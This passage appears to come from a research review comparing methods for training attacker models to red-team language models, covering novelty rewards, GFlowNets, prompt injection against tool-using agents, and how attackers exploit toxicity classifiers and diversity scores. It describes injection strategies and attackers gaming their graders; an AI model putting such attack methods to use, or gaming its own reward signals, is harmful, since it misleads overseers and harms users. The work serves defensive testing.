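Here p(y) is the classifier's probability that the answer y is toxic, and E averages over the target's possible answers. The second factor favours prompts to which the starting model π_ref assigns high probability. β and γ control how sharply the first and second factors, respectively, separate good prompts from bad ones. If the target always gives the same answer, the first factor is p^(1/β). At β = 0.1, this factor is then about 1,000 times as large for a prompt that scores 0.8 as for one that scores 0.4, but only 1.13 times as large as for one that scores 0.79.

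With γ = 1, this gives the same ideal attacker as the basic objective with a KL penalty. That objective's optimum is π_ref(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z, and the two formulas match when r(x) is the average of log p(y). Lee and colleagues note that GFlowNets for sequences are equivalent to reinforcement learning with an entropy reward. Any advantage must therefore come from the choice of constants or from how training approaches the ideal attacker.

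Training minimises a squared error for each prompt, called the trajectory balance loss:

L(x) = ( log Z_θ + log π_θ(x) − log R(x) )²

The attacker's probability for the prompt is π_θ(x), and Z_θ is an estimate of the total reward of all possible prompts, which can't be summed directly. If the error is zero for every prompt, then π_θ(x) = R(x)/Z_θ, as intended. When the attacker writes a rewarding prompt too rarely, the update makes that prompt more likely. The loss also lowers a prompt's probability once it exceeds the prompt's share of the total reward, which reward maximisation does not do.

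The loss can be computed for any prompt, even one the current attacker would not write. Lee and colleagues therefore mix new prompts with stored ones from earlier in training, and sample some of the new ones at a higher temperature. An attacker that has drifted towards one tactic thus keeps learning from others it found before, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning.

In a second stage, they keep every prompt from training that passes thresholds for both toxicity and naturalness, then return to the starting model and train it to imitate these prompts. Prompts that barely pass count as much as the best ones, which evens out the attacker's output. The second stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first.

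### GFlowNets against a novelty reward

Lee and colleagues compared their two-stage GFlowNet method with a novelty-rewarded attacker modelled on CRT, using five targets and 10,000 prompts from each trained attacker. Against GPT-2 and Dolly, which lack safety training, the novelty-rewarded attacker found effective prompts, but they were less varied than the GFlowNet's. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it balanced effectiveness and variety moderately well but fell well short of the two-stage method. Against Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat, none of its prompts drew an answer with a toxicity score above 0.2.

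In that failure, the attacker's prompts were varied but ineffective, which is the opposite of collapse. Against Llama-2, the novelty-rewarded attacker's prompts had a mean embedding distance of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the two-stage GFlowNet, but the GFlowNet succeeded 63% of the time and the novelty-rewarded attacker never succeeded. Gemma-2b-it was not simply too hard to attack, because an attacker trained without a novelty reward succeeded 98% of the time by repeating nearly the same prompt. The novelty terms may have outweighed the success reward. However, the two attackers used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the novelty reward.

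The GFlowNet also struggled against safety-trained targets. Its success rate against Gemma-2b-it was 12% without the second stage and 85% with it. Lee and colleagues suspect that rewards become too rare when a target refuses most requests. They also found the first stage very sensitive to β. As they varied β from 0.01 to 1, the attacker tended to lose either most of its diversity or most of its success. Retraining on the collected prompts largely removed this sensitivity.

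CRT might benefit from the same retraining, since it also collects many varied successful attacks over a run. Lee and colleagues tried this only against Llama-2, where CRT had produced no successful attacks to imitate, so Dolly would have been a better test.

Zhao and colleagues also object to the GFlowNet approach's dependence on an initial dataset of 3,003 hand-curated toxic prompts, whereas CRT can start from scratch. They argue that matching a reward distribution gives the attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of attack during training. The objection has some merit for a tester who wants to find unfamiliar failures, but the stored prompts and higher sampling temperatures provide some exploration.

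### Why GFlowNets can also collapse

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) used the GFlowNet as a baseline. The team trained attackers with 1.5 billion parameters against a target of the same size. Each trained attacker wrote 1,024 prompts, and the team grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity, with a threshold of 0.7. They call the number of groups "unique attacks". The table gives averages over three trials, and the number of successes is the success rate times 1,024.

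| Method | Success | Successful prompts | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 2.5% | 26 | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning, no novelty reward | 91.7% | 939 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with curiosity | 36.8% | 376 | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 960 | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 948 | 134 |

This is the worst result for curiosity on diversity. The curiosity reward lowered the success rate by 55 percentage points and raised the number of groups found by one, an increase well within the variation between trials. Few-shot prompting, which involves no reinforcement learning, found five times as many groups with far fewer successes. Rainbow Teaming, which searches for varied attacks by repeatedly rewriting old ones instead of training an attacker, found 33 groups.

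The ordinary GFlowNet also did poorly. Its Self-BLEU was 0.98, where 1 is the most repetitive, and only 2% of its three-word sequences were distinct. Kwon and colleagues took their implementation from Lee and colleagues, but they describe only the trajectory balance training and apparently left out the second stage, which had greatly improved the original.

They trace the instability partly to Z_θ, the estimated total reward. If the estimate is too low, R(x)/Z_θ is too high for every prompt, and the update pushes the attacker to generate every prompt in the batch more often, including those it already generates often enough. These errors would cancel out over a very large number of prompts drawn from the current attacker, but they don't in a batch of 12, the size used here. The updates are therefore noisy, and the attacker may settle on whatever prompts it happened to sample.

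Their solution is to compare two prompts at a time:

L(a, b) = ( log[ π_θ(a) / π_θ(b) ] − log[ R(a) / R(b) ] )²

Z is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. Kwon and colleagues prove that the ideal attacker stays the same. They also ignore pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because the difference might only reflect random variation in the target's answers or the classifier's scores.

In an ablation, the ordinary loss produced 67 unique attacks and the pairwise loss 108. Two simpler methods, replacing the estimate of Z with the batch's mean or median, produced 106 and 110. This supports the claim that estimating Z causes trouble, but it doesn't show that the pairwise loss is better than the simpler methods. Ignoring near-equal pairs, which requires the pairwise form, raised the number to 121.

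Changing the reward's fluency term had a larger effect. With the ordinary loss, the number of unique attacks rose from 14 to 67 when Kwon and colleagues replaced the naturalness factor π_ref(x) with a filter that rejects a prompt only if its least likely words are too improbable. Without any fluency term, the attacker produced gibberish, which the classifier scored mildly high, and found no successful attacks. The baseline's apparent collapse may therefore come more from a reward that kept it too close to its starting model than from the unstable estimate.

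Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), an independent group, had some success with the original two-stage method. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, they used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter attacker against Gemma3-4b. Its success rate was 79%, compared with 8% for an attacker that was only fine-tuned on example attacks. Its attacks were also more varied, with a mean embedding similarity of 0.54 rather than 0.62, although the group still considers this high and counts it as a weakness. They didn't test a novelty-rewarded attacker, so their results don't show which of the two approaches works better.

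### A diversity term in a general-purpose attacker

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA aimed to build an attacker that could pursue any goal a tester described in words, including goals it had not been trained on. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, which compares prompts within a group. Much of the variety in the attacker's prompts came from its instructions, each of which contained a specific example of the goal and a suggested way to disguise the request. Even so, the best attackers' successful prompts were slightly less varied on average than those of the untrained model.

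To counter this, Padmakumar and colleagues added a reward for prompts with low average embedding similarity to a fixed set of reference attacks, which the attacker model had written before training. In CRT, by contrast, the history grows with every prompt. The fixed set discourages the attacker from resembling its starting model, but repeating a prompt never lowers its reward.

With Qwen3-8B as both target and judge and one pass through the training data, the diversity term slightly reduced success on the training goals, but it increased success on unfamiliar goals and made successful prompts more varied than the untrained model's. The team also added the term to the configuration that had worked best without it, which used Gemma-3-12b-it as target and judge and three passes through the data. Training broke down in that run, and the attacker ended with extremely low success even on the training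 goals.

Padmakumar and colleagues call the breakdown inexplicable and suggest that further tuning might fix it. They gave success and diversity equal weight and ran each configuration once. The breakdown may have occurred because an attacker can easily become less similar to a set of reference attacks by writing prompts that are no longer attacks. If a success adds 0.2 to the reward, as the paper states for both runs, lowering the average similarity by 0.2 adds just as much. But the run that worked had the same reward, so this can't be the full explanation. The target, the judge and the length of training all changed between the two runs, and any of them could have made the difference.

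### Why the estimates differ

The four studies that compare a CRT-style attacker with success-only training differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Attacker | History | Prompts scored for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Close to CRT's set-up | All earlier prompts | Successes collected during training |
| Beutel and colleagues | About the size of GPT-3.5 | Last ten batches | All prompts from the finished attacker |
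| Lee and colleagues | Under a billion parameters | All earlier prompts | All prompts from the finished attacker |
| Kwon and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | Stored prompts in a buffer | Successes from the finished attacker |

The choice of measure is the best-tested explanation, because several measures can be applied to the same prompts. In Zhao and colleagues' results, DiveR-CT's advantage over CRT ranged from 5% to 45% depending on the measure. In Kwon and colleagues' results, Stable-GFlowNet found over six times as many groups as few-shot prompting, but its average embedding distance was lower, at 0.48 against 0.72. Average distance measures only how far apart the prompts are, while the number of groups also rises with the number of successes. The choice of measure can't explain why CRT's success rate fell so much in some studies.

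Experiments also partly support the explanation based on weights. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, CRT's success rate varied between 44% and 87% as its weight on success changed, and the switch to 16 neighbours showed that a weight chosen for one version of the reward doesn't suit another. It is still conjecture that better weights would make CRT succeed on targets with safety training. Lee and colleagues say they found it hard to balance diversity and toxicity even with the novelty terms, which suggests that tuning may not be enough, but they don't report a systematic search for better weights.

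Whether a study scored the training pool or the finished attacker fits the pattern of results best, though no one has tested this explanation directly. CRT did very well when Hong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues scored the prompts it had collected over a whole run, and much worse in the three studies that sampled from the finished attacker. A growing history would produce this pattern if it pushed the attacker from one narrow set of prompts to the next. Zhao and colleagues observed that their CRT runs drifted in one direction, which is consistent with this explanation. A direct test would need only one CRT training run, followed by scoring both the pool and a fresh sample from the final attacker.

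Beutel and colleagues' sampling method may have made the difference larger, though this too is untested. They set the temperature to 0, so the attacker always chose its most likely next word, and any variety had to come from the goals and its earlier attempts. The untrained attacker still scored 0.24 because it followed its varied instructions. CRT's reward did not specifically encourage the attacker to follow them, and a temperature of 0 would hide any randomness the entropy bonus had preserved.

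There is little evidence that the attacker's size matters. Lee and colleagues' novelty-rewarded attacker failed even though it was small, and when they used a one-billion-parameter attacker with their own method, both success and diversity improved. A larger attacker might still do worse with a novelty reward, since it starts with stronger habits and the published weights come from a tiny model, but no group has trained small and large attackers with the same novelty reward against the same target.

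## Checks on what the success and diversity scores count

The experiments described so far score success and diversity automatically. The attacker is trained to raise both scores, so it will also exploit errors in either. A few groups have tested for this by reading the prompts and answers or by rescoring them with a different method.

### Toxic answers from Llama 2

Hong and colleagues tried CRT on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model with extensive preference training. In a published test on a standard set of prompts, 0% of the model's answers were toxic. CRT, using the same tiny attacker model as before, found 196 prompts whose answers were classified as toxic. For this experiment, the team switched to the classifier from the published test, which was trained on ToxiGen, a collection of implicit hate speech.

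The paper prints 14 different examples. Most of the prompts are odd but innocent questions about pets, children or sport, and the answers are polite. When asked how to tell whether a cat is a good friend, Llama 2 replied that cats can't be friends with humans because they aren't sentient. The classifier gave this answer a 98.7% probability of being toxic. Another answer, scored at 94%, told the user that becoming a doctor was not a realistic option for a language model. Many of the answers are false, and some are absurd, but none contains a slur, a threat or dangerous advice.

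Ten of the 14 answers contain an objection that the question makes no sense or isn't factually coherent. That wording comes almost directly from the instructions that Hong and colleagues placed before every prompt, which directed Llama 2 to explain the problem if a question was nonsensical or incoherent. Its explanations often deny that some group can do something, for example that children can make decisions. Hateful text often makes similar claims, so a classifier trained on implicit hate speech might mistake these explanations for it. If so, the attacker's questions on many subjects triggered a single quirk in how the instructions and the classifier interact.

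Hong and colleagues selected the examples, so the examples can't show what share of the 196 hits were false alarms. However, anyone trying to demonstrate toxic answers would have little reason to print unconvincing ones, unless they were holding back the most offensive. Classifier errors alone could also account for the total. If this run produced about 40,000 prompts, like the other instruction runs, the 196 hits are 0.49% of them. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200 would produce about 200 hits even if the attacker had elicited no toxic answers. CRT's training also encouraged the attacker to find such errors, because they earned the same reward as real failures.

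The team also ran a small pilot with people. Sixteen participants, drawn from the authors and their colleagues, each spent five minutes trying to get a toxic answer from the same model. They wrote 100 prompts in total, and no answer scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues see this as a sign of the strength of automated red-teaming, but the comparison is weak. At a success rate of 0.49%, CRT itself would have drawn a blank on 100 prompts about 61% of the time:

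(1 − 0.0049)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The participants also had a different goal from the attacker, which was trained to get a high score. They were trying to provoke toxicity, so they were unlikely to ask about friendship with a cat. We would expect the pilot's result if Llama 2 gave hardly any toxic answers to either the participants or the attacker.

### How often other classifiers agree

Hong and colleagues knew that an attacker might exploit its classifier, and they checked for this using Dolly's answers. Scores from two other toxicity classifiers correlated with the training classifier's scores at 0.95 and 0.92. This is good evidence that the classifiers rank the answers similarly, but weaker evidence that they give similar counts of failures, because correlation ignores the threshold. If one classifier scores two answers 0.6 and 0.8 and another scores them 0.3 and 0.4, both rank the answers the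 same way, but at a threshold of 0.5 the first gives two failures and the second none.

They also asked GPT-4 to label 3,000 answers from each red-teaming method as toxic or not toxic. The table gives the share of answers in each combination.

| | Classifier: not toxic | Classifier: toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

The classifier flagged 44.5% of the answers as toxic, and GPT-4 agreed on 23.6% of all answers. That gives a precision of 0.53 for toxic answers, which are the ones a success rate counts. Hong and colleagues report a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94 and conclude that the two models largely agree, but those figures match the agreement on answers that are *not* toxic.

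GPT-4 rejected nearly half of the classifier's positives even though its instructions gave a broad definition of toxicity, which covered anything sexual, impolite or scary, and anything that might make someone uncomfortable. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, so the true share of false positives could be higher or lower. The table combines all the methods, so it doesn't show whether CRT's successes were more reliable than the baselines'.

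Zhao and colleagues compared methods by rescoring all the prompts from training with a second classifier that had played no part in the attackers' rewards. The attacker trained only for success had a much lower success rate on the second classifier. The success rates of CRT and DiveR-CT also fell considerably at the highest level of success. They fell less at the middle level, and at the lowest level they were higher on the second classifier than on the first. At all three levels, DiveR-CT had a higher success rate than CRT on the second classifier, although their rates on the first were similar.

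This pattern fits the argument for a success threshold. An attacker pushes a score from 0.8 towards 0.99 partly by finding whatever the classifier overrates, and a second classifier probably overrates slightly different things. DiveR-CT has less incentive to push the score higher once its average passes the threshold.

This check has some weaknesses. The second classifier is DaNLP's da-electra-hatespeech-detection, so it was apparently built for Danish, but the answers were in English. Its threshold may also be stricter or looser than the first classifier's, so the size of a drop doesn't measure false alarms. The differences between methods are more informative, but they are not very reliable for the success-only attacker. It wrote only a handful of distinct prompts, so its result depends largely on how the second classifier happened to judge a few answers.

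OpenAI's researchers acknowledge the same risk in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. An attacker can appear successful by finding a weakness in either the target or the grader, which the researchers call an open problem. They used the same moderation classifier for the reward and the final score in their jailbreaking experiments, so the results can't show whether an attack exploited the target or the grader.

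### Padding and other easy ways to look varied

The diversity scores have similar problems. Beutel and colleagues read the attacks from their curiosity baseline and found them "fairly uniform to the human eye", even though by their measure these attacks were four times as diverse as those from success-only training. In the examples they print, the attacker wrote the same string of loosely connected words, some joined by underscores, for two unrelated goals. By the tenth attempt it had changed only the end of the string. The settings they list for this baseline don't include a gibberish penalty, which may be why the attacker kept writing such strings.

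They also found that an attacker can easily raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text. To see why this works, suppose that an encoder simply adds up the vectors for the two halves of a prompt. Two prompts contain the same attack, with vector c, followed by unrelated padding, with vectors p₁ and p₂. If all three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, then

cos(c + p₁, c + p₂) = 1 / (√2 · √2) = 0.5

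The padding halves the similarity, from 1 to 0.5, although the attack is the same. Padding also raises an n-gram diversity score, because if half of each prompt is new text, about half of its word sequences will be new. Real encoders don't add vectors up this neatly, but the incentive to pad is the same. The original CRT attackers were limited to 10 or 20 tokens, which left little room for padding, so the problem is more serious for the larger attackers that write whole paragraphs.

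Length may also have affected the comparison between CRT and DiveR-CT, because DiveR-CT's prompts were slightly longer at every level of success. Zhao and colleagues therefore added two measures that they describe as insensitive to length: the share of word sequences that are distinct, and the entropy of the word sequences. At the middle level of success, 67.3% of CRT's three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 64.8% of DiveR-CT's. For two-word sequences, the shares were 34.2% and 34.3%. Entropy was also nearly tied. Yet a Vendi score computed from n-grams on the same runs was 0.56 for CRT and 0.96 for DiveR-CT. All of these measures concern wording, so even a ranking of the two methods by variety of wording depends on the formula. DiveR-CT's lead was clearer at the highest level of success, where 55.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 44.4% of CRT's.

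Zhao and colleagues also compared the attacks with an outside collection of toxic queries, which comes closer to measuring coverage. Lowering CRT's weight on success from 1.0 to 0.4 had made its wording more varied by Self-BLEU, but its overlap with the collection in three-word sequences fell from 0.004 to 0.001. Relaxing DiveR-CT's threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 raised its overlap slightly, from 0.006 to 0.008. CRT may have moved away from the known attacks by finding new kinds of attack or just by using stranger phrasing, and n-gram overlap doesn't distinguish the two. The untrained attacker had the highest overlap, at 0.045, so much of this score probably reflects ordinary English.

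### Several attempts at the same goal

Beutel and colleagues changed the reward in several ways to deal with padding and repeated tactics. Their attacker makes several attempts at each goal, five in training and ten in testing. After each one, it receives a message that reports whether the attempt succeeded, warns it if the attempt was too similar to earlier ones, and asks for a different prompt. From the second attempt on, the attacker earns a diversity reward based on its most similar earlier attempt:

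R_div = 1 − max cos( φ(p_t), φ(p_T) ), over the earlier attempts t < T

CRT's attacker never receives the history that determines its novelty reward, so it can only respond by gradually changing what it tends to write. The OpenAI attacker receives its earlier attempts as input, so a single trained model can learn to write something different each time. But those attempts cover only one goal, so the attacker could use the same ten tactics for every goal without losing any reward.

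A length penalty discourages padding. It barely changes the reward for attacks up to a length of 100, but multiplies it by 0.75 at 150 and by about 0.5 from 200 on. Beutel and colleagues also consider short, simple attacks more valuable because real users are more likely to come across them by accident.

They multiply the separate rewards instead of adding them:

R = R_success × R_example × R_div × R_length

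R_example applies only to the first attempt and rewards the attacker for writing an attack similar to an example of its assigned goal. The examples are varied, so this also keeps attacks on different goals different from each other.

Multiplying the scores instead of adding them changes which prompts earn the most. Under CRT's sum, an unusual prompt that mostly fails can earn more than a familiar one that works. Suppose the familiar prompt scores 0.9 for success and 0.2 for novelty, and the unusual one scores 0.1 and 0.8. Their products are 0.18 and 0.08, so the familiar prompt earns more. A prompt that scores 0.6 on both earns 0.36, more than either. A complete failure earns nothing however novel it is, and so does an exact copy of an earlier prompt, however successful. However, when one factor is close to zero, the others barely affect the reward, so the attacker learns little from them.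 Beutel and colleagues therefore keep the length factor above 0.5.

### Removing the goal from the comparison

Attacks with varied goals can still follow one pattern, such as asking for a satirical article about a different harmful act each time. An ordinary embedding may place these requests far apart because their subjects differ. *CoFiBreak* (2026) raises the same general objection, that a request's intent confounds embedding distance.

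Beutel and colleagues try to separate the two by removing from each embedding the directions that encode the goal. They take the embeddings of all the example attacks in a batch and find perpendicular directions q₁, q₂, … of length 1 that together span them. They then subtract each attack's component along those directions:

φ_style(x) = φ(x) − Σⱼ ( φ(x) · qⱼ ) qⱼ

The remainder is called the style of the attack. In a two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis encodes the goal and the vertical axis encodes the style. Attack A is at (0.8, 0.6), attack B at (−0.8, 0.6) and attack C at (0.8, −0.6). Subtracting the horizontal component leaves (0, 0.6) for A and B, and (0, −0.6) for C.

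| Pair | Ordinary similarity | Similarity after projection |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (same style, different goals) | −0.28 | 1 |
| A and C (same goal, different styles) | 0.28 | −1 |

By ordinary similarity, A and B are the more different pair, so an attacker could earn novelty by changing the subject and keeping its tactic. After the projection, A and B count as identical and only a change of style earns a reward. (With one dimension left, the similarity can only be 1 or −1. Real embeddings leave many dimensions and so give values in between.)

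The remainder is broader than the word "style" suggests, because it includes everything the example attacks don't encode, including tactics as well as tone, spelling, length and padding. The result also depends on the batch. If a batch contained as many linearly independent examples as the embedding has dimensions, the projection would remove everything.

The table shows how Beutel and colleagues' own attackers did in the GPT-4 Turbo test that also included the curiosity baseline. The scores in the last column come from another grader, a language model that checked whether each answer met the assigned goal.

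| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success (moderation classifier) | Success at the assigned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per goal in training | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Several attempts | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Several attempts, goal removed | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.03 |

The curiosity baseline, CRT, had a style diversity of 0.21, against 0.05 for success-only training and 0.67 for the untrained attacker. All three new attackers beat CRT on both kinds of diversity and on average success. Removing the goal from the comparison raised style diversity from 0.38 to 0.48 but lowered success somewhat. However, like CRT, the attacker did best on the measure it was trained on, which Beutel and colleagues say they expected.

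The last column shows how often the answers did what the attacker had been told to elicit. CRT managed this 1% of the time and success-only training never did, although the classifier flagged most of the answers. Beutel and colleagues explain that their attacker often ignored its goal and optimised for the moderation classifier instead. Their success reward is the average of the moderation score and the goal grader's score, so an attack that triggers the classifier and ignores the goal can still earn half the reward. Multiplying the other rewards was meant to prevent this kind of trade-off. Because the attacker can ignore its goals, a list of 5,000 varied goals doesn't guarantee varied failures.

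The researchers also tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output to make a model do something its user didn't request. Only the goal grader scored success here, so an attack that ignored its goal couldn't count as a success. Overall diversity was almost the same for all three trained attackers, between 0.20 and 0.21. Style diversity was 0.56 with one attempt in training, 0.50 with several and 0.62 with the goal removed. The spread between runs was as high as 0.15, so the gain from removing the goal is uncertain.

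In the printed injections, the attacker trained on style varied its tone and often added a casual remark or sign-off, but it kept asking the model to put the same kind of content before its normal answer. Beutel and colleagues see these examples as evidence that the style reward works, and the wording does vary more than with their other attackers. But some of that variety seems to come from the added remarks and sign-offs. A new sign-off is still padding, and a short one escapes the length penalty.

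### Rewarding new strategies

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses tactics more directly. It examines two existing methods for training attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on prompt injections against AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search. RL-Hammer can reward low n-gram overlap or high embedding distance between injections, and PISmith uses an entropy bonus that shrinks once the attacker succeeds often enough. Neither method is CRT, but both use the same kinds of term as CRT.

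According to He and colleagues, RL-Hammer's developers had reported that its attacker satisfied the diversity rewards by changing capitalization and wording, or by adding irrelevant text at the start, while reusing the same strategy. Here, a strategy is the way an injection overrides the user's request, such as by claiming that the user's task is already complete. He and colleagues therefore built a reward for strategies the attacker hasn't used before.

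A language model writes a short explanation of how each successful injection diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An encoder then turns the explanation, not the injection itself, into a vector. Two injections with no words in common can therefore have similar vectors if they work in the same way.

The next step reduces thousands of overlapping explanations to a small set of basic strategies. Put the explanation vectors side by side in a table X. The method looks for a smaller table D, whose columns are the basic strategies, and a table of weights Γ that minimise

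½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α Σ |Γ|

The first term is small when combinations of the basic strategies reproduce the explanations accurately. The second term penalises the weights, so each explanation uses only a few strategies. An injection that combines two tricks can have a large weight on both, whereas simple grouping would assign it to only one. A language model then names and describes each strategy, and He and colleagues merge near-duplicates.

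To judge a new injection, the system finds the strategies in this dictionary that best reproduce its explanation. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how completely those strategies account for the way the injection works. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this is the explainability score, ES. The reward for novelty is

r_new = success × ( 1 − ES )

A successful injection with a rating of 4 has an ES of 0.75 and receives a reward of 0.25. A rating of 1 means the strategy isn't in the dictionary, and a successful injection with that rating receives the full reward of 1. A failed injection receives nothing, however original it is, so the attacker can't get this reward by producing broken text.

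The system rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the old strategies. If the dictionary never changed, the attacker could find one new strategy and repeat it for the full reward. If it covered only recent injections, the attacker could return to strategies it had used before, as it can in CRT with a ten-batch history. The attacker can still repeat a new strategy for the full reward until the next rebuild.

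He and colleagues tested for collapse by building a dictionary from all the injections each attacker had found up to a given point in training. They then measured how well it explained injections from ChatInject, an attack none of the attackers had seen. Higher scores are better here because they mean the attacker has already found strategies that outside attacks use.

| Attacker | Score with Qwen3-4B as the target | Score with Llama-3.1-8B as the target |
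|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | levelled off near 0.20 | levelled off near 0.35 |
| PISmith | flat or falling after the first two dictionaries | flat or falling after the first two dictionaries |
| PIPETTE | about 0.60 | about 0.77 |

RL-Hammer and PISmith kept finding successful injections, but these added little to what their dictionaries could explain, which supports the claim that both attackers were mostly rewording a few strategies. This evidence is stronger than another diversity score because it compares the attackers' strategies with attacks from outside the experiment.

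The comparison doesn't measure coverage alone. Each new dictionary draws on all the earlier injections plus some more, so it should explain at least as much as the previous one, yet PISmith's scores sometimes fell. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies dominate the first term of the formula and crowd out rare ones. A dictionary might therefore omit a strategy that the attacker found. ChatInject is also only one family of attacks, those that imitate the formatting of chat messages, so the scores show little about other families.

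Language models also assign most of the scores, both in the reward and in the test. PIPETTE's attacker trained to get low explainability scores from such a grader, so part of its lead may come from learning what these graders score as new. The grader's input includes the injection, which is written to divert language models from their instructions. There is no sign that an injection manipulated its grader, but the design does not rule this out.

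### What the attacker learns from each kind of novelty

Suppose an attacker's only working tactic is to present a harmful request as a scene in a story. If the novelty reward measures wording, the easiest way to earn it is to retell the same story in different words, much as Tava's attackers did without any novelty reward.

When the reward is for embedding distance, the attacker has to change more of the content, but changing the setting or the subject is enough. It can move the story from a bank to a ship, or add unrelated text after it. Removing the goal from the embedding reduces the reward for changing the subject and shifts the incentive towards tone and format. The attacker might then learn to write the same scene as a letter or in slang.

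A reward for new strategies gives almost no credit for any of these changes if the labels are accurate. The attacker has to drop the story and find another approach, perhaps presenting the request as research, which is much closer to what a tester wants. But if the target's real weakness is that it complies with any request that has a harmless-sounding purpose, the story and the research project exploit the same weakness, and one repair could stop both. Conversely, the same story might draw out private data in one case and dangerous advice in another. These are different failures, but the second would count as old because it uses the same strategy.

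The Llama 2 examples show that success and diversity scores can be misleading at the same time. The questions range from cats to college football, so they differ in wording and almost certainly in embedding, and every answer scored above the toxicity threshold. An attacker could collect hundreds of such prompts and score well on both measures without finding one harmful answer. Labeling the prompts by strategy might reveal that most of them use slightly incoherent questions, but it would still rely on the classifier to determine whether the attacks had succeeded.

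All three kinds of novelty reward compare the attacker's prompts, but the failure is in the target's answer. To find out whether two prompts expose different weaknesses, a tester has to read the answers, or fix the target so that one prompt fails and see whether the other still works.

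## Tests of whether more varied prompts are more useful

Developers can also test a whole collection of prompts by training the target to refuse them, then trying other attacks on it. If variety matters, a target trained on varied prompts should resist unfamiliar attacks better than one trained on repetitive prompts.

This test doesn't rely on a diversity score, but its results can still be misleading. A more varied collection may also be larger or contain stronger attacks. If one attacker supplies 5,000 working prompts of ten kinds and another supplies 500 of two kinds, the first set could produce a better defence because it has more kinds or because it has 4,500 more prompts. The target may also have learned to refuse more requests of every sort, including harmless ones, which would make it more resistant to attacks but less useful.

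A well-controlled experiment would draw two sets of attacks from one pool of successful attacks, one varied and one narrow, with the same size and average success score. The developer would train a copy of the target model on each set, then test both copies on attacks from outside the pool and on harmless requests. None of the studies below did this, though some controlled for some of the confounding factors.

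### Training a target to refuse

Zhao and colleagues compared prompts from success-only training, CRT and DiveR-CT. They kept the prompts whose answers scored above 0.5 for toxicity and paired each with a random refusal from a list of 50 written by GPT-4 Turbo. For each refusal, they added two examples from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. They then fine-tuned the original target, the small instruction-following GPT-2, on each mixture, producing nine models from three seeds per method.

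Zhao and colleagues tested these models on three separate attack collections: AART, SAP and AdvBench. The models trained on DiveR-CT's prompts resisted the attacks best, followed by those trained on CRT's prompts and then those trained on prompts from success-only training. They give the sizes of these gaps only in a chart.

CRT's lead over success-only training is the most direct evidence that a novelty reward helps to repair a target. The fixed ratio should have given every method the same number of refusals, so the lead didn't come from having more examples. But success-only training had found only a handful of distinct attacks, so its examples must have been mostly copies. That makes it a weak baseline, because a target trained on many different attacks could easily learn more than one trained on a few attacks repeated thousands of times. The CRT attacker also used the reduced success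 weight of 0.4, which had made its wording more varied.

DiveR-CT and CRT are a closer match, since both attackers had success rates of about 69% and neither set consisted mainly of copies. Zhao and colleagues think DiveR-CT's prompts worked better because they covered a broader range of attacks. However, when they rescored the attacks with a second classifier, DiveR-CT had a higher success rate than CRT, so its set may have contained more genuine failures as well as more varied ones.

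To check for side effects, the researchers tested the models on four general benchmarks (HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and Winogrande). Fine-tuning generally didn't lower the scores, perhaps because the Alpaca examples preserved the models' ability to answer ordinary requests. But a model can do well on multiple-choice questions and still refuse harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill weeds. The benchmarks don't measure such over-refusal, so they can't rule out that it accounts for part of DiveR-CT's advantage.

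Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Gemma-2b-it, which already had safety training. They took 1,024 prompts from each of six methods, had Gemma write refusals to them, and fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma on each set. They then tested each copy on prompts from all six methods and used Llama Guard to score the answers.

The copy trained on prompts from the two-stage GFlowNet was the most robust to the other reinforcement learning attackers. Resisting some of them was easy, though. The success-only attacker wrote nearly the same prompt every time, and the CRT-style attacker had never succeeded against Gemma even before the fine-tuning. The reverse result is more informative: none of the other five copies could defend against the two-stage GFlowNet's prompts. (Lee and colleagues also give the sizes of these differences only in a chart.)

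Each method supplied 1,024 prompts, but at the success rates Lee and colleagues measured against Gemma, these would include about 1,010 working attacks from success-only training, 870 from the two-stage GFlowNet, 190 from few-shot prompting and 120 from the GFlowNet without its second stage. The two-stage GFlowNet's advantage over the last two could therefore come from having several times as many working attacks. This can't explain its advantage over success-only training, which had slightly more working attacks but almost no variety. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the clearest result comes from comparing varied prompts with copies.

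The experiment can't test whether a novelty reward helps, because the CRT-style attacker's set contained no working attacks. Gemma was learning to refuse prompts that it already handled safely, and if some of those prompts were harmless, it may have learned to refuse harmless requests too. Lee and colleagues report that the copy trained on the two-stage GFlowNet's prompts performed about as well as before on six general tasks, but those tasks have the same limitation as Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks. Lee and colleagues also don't mention mixing ordinary instructions into the fine-tuning data, so over-refusal was a greater risk here.

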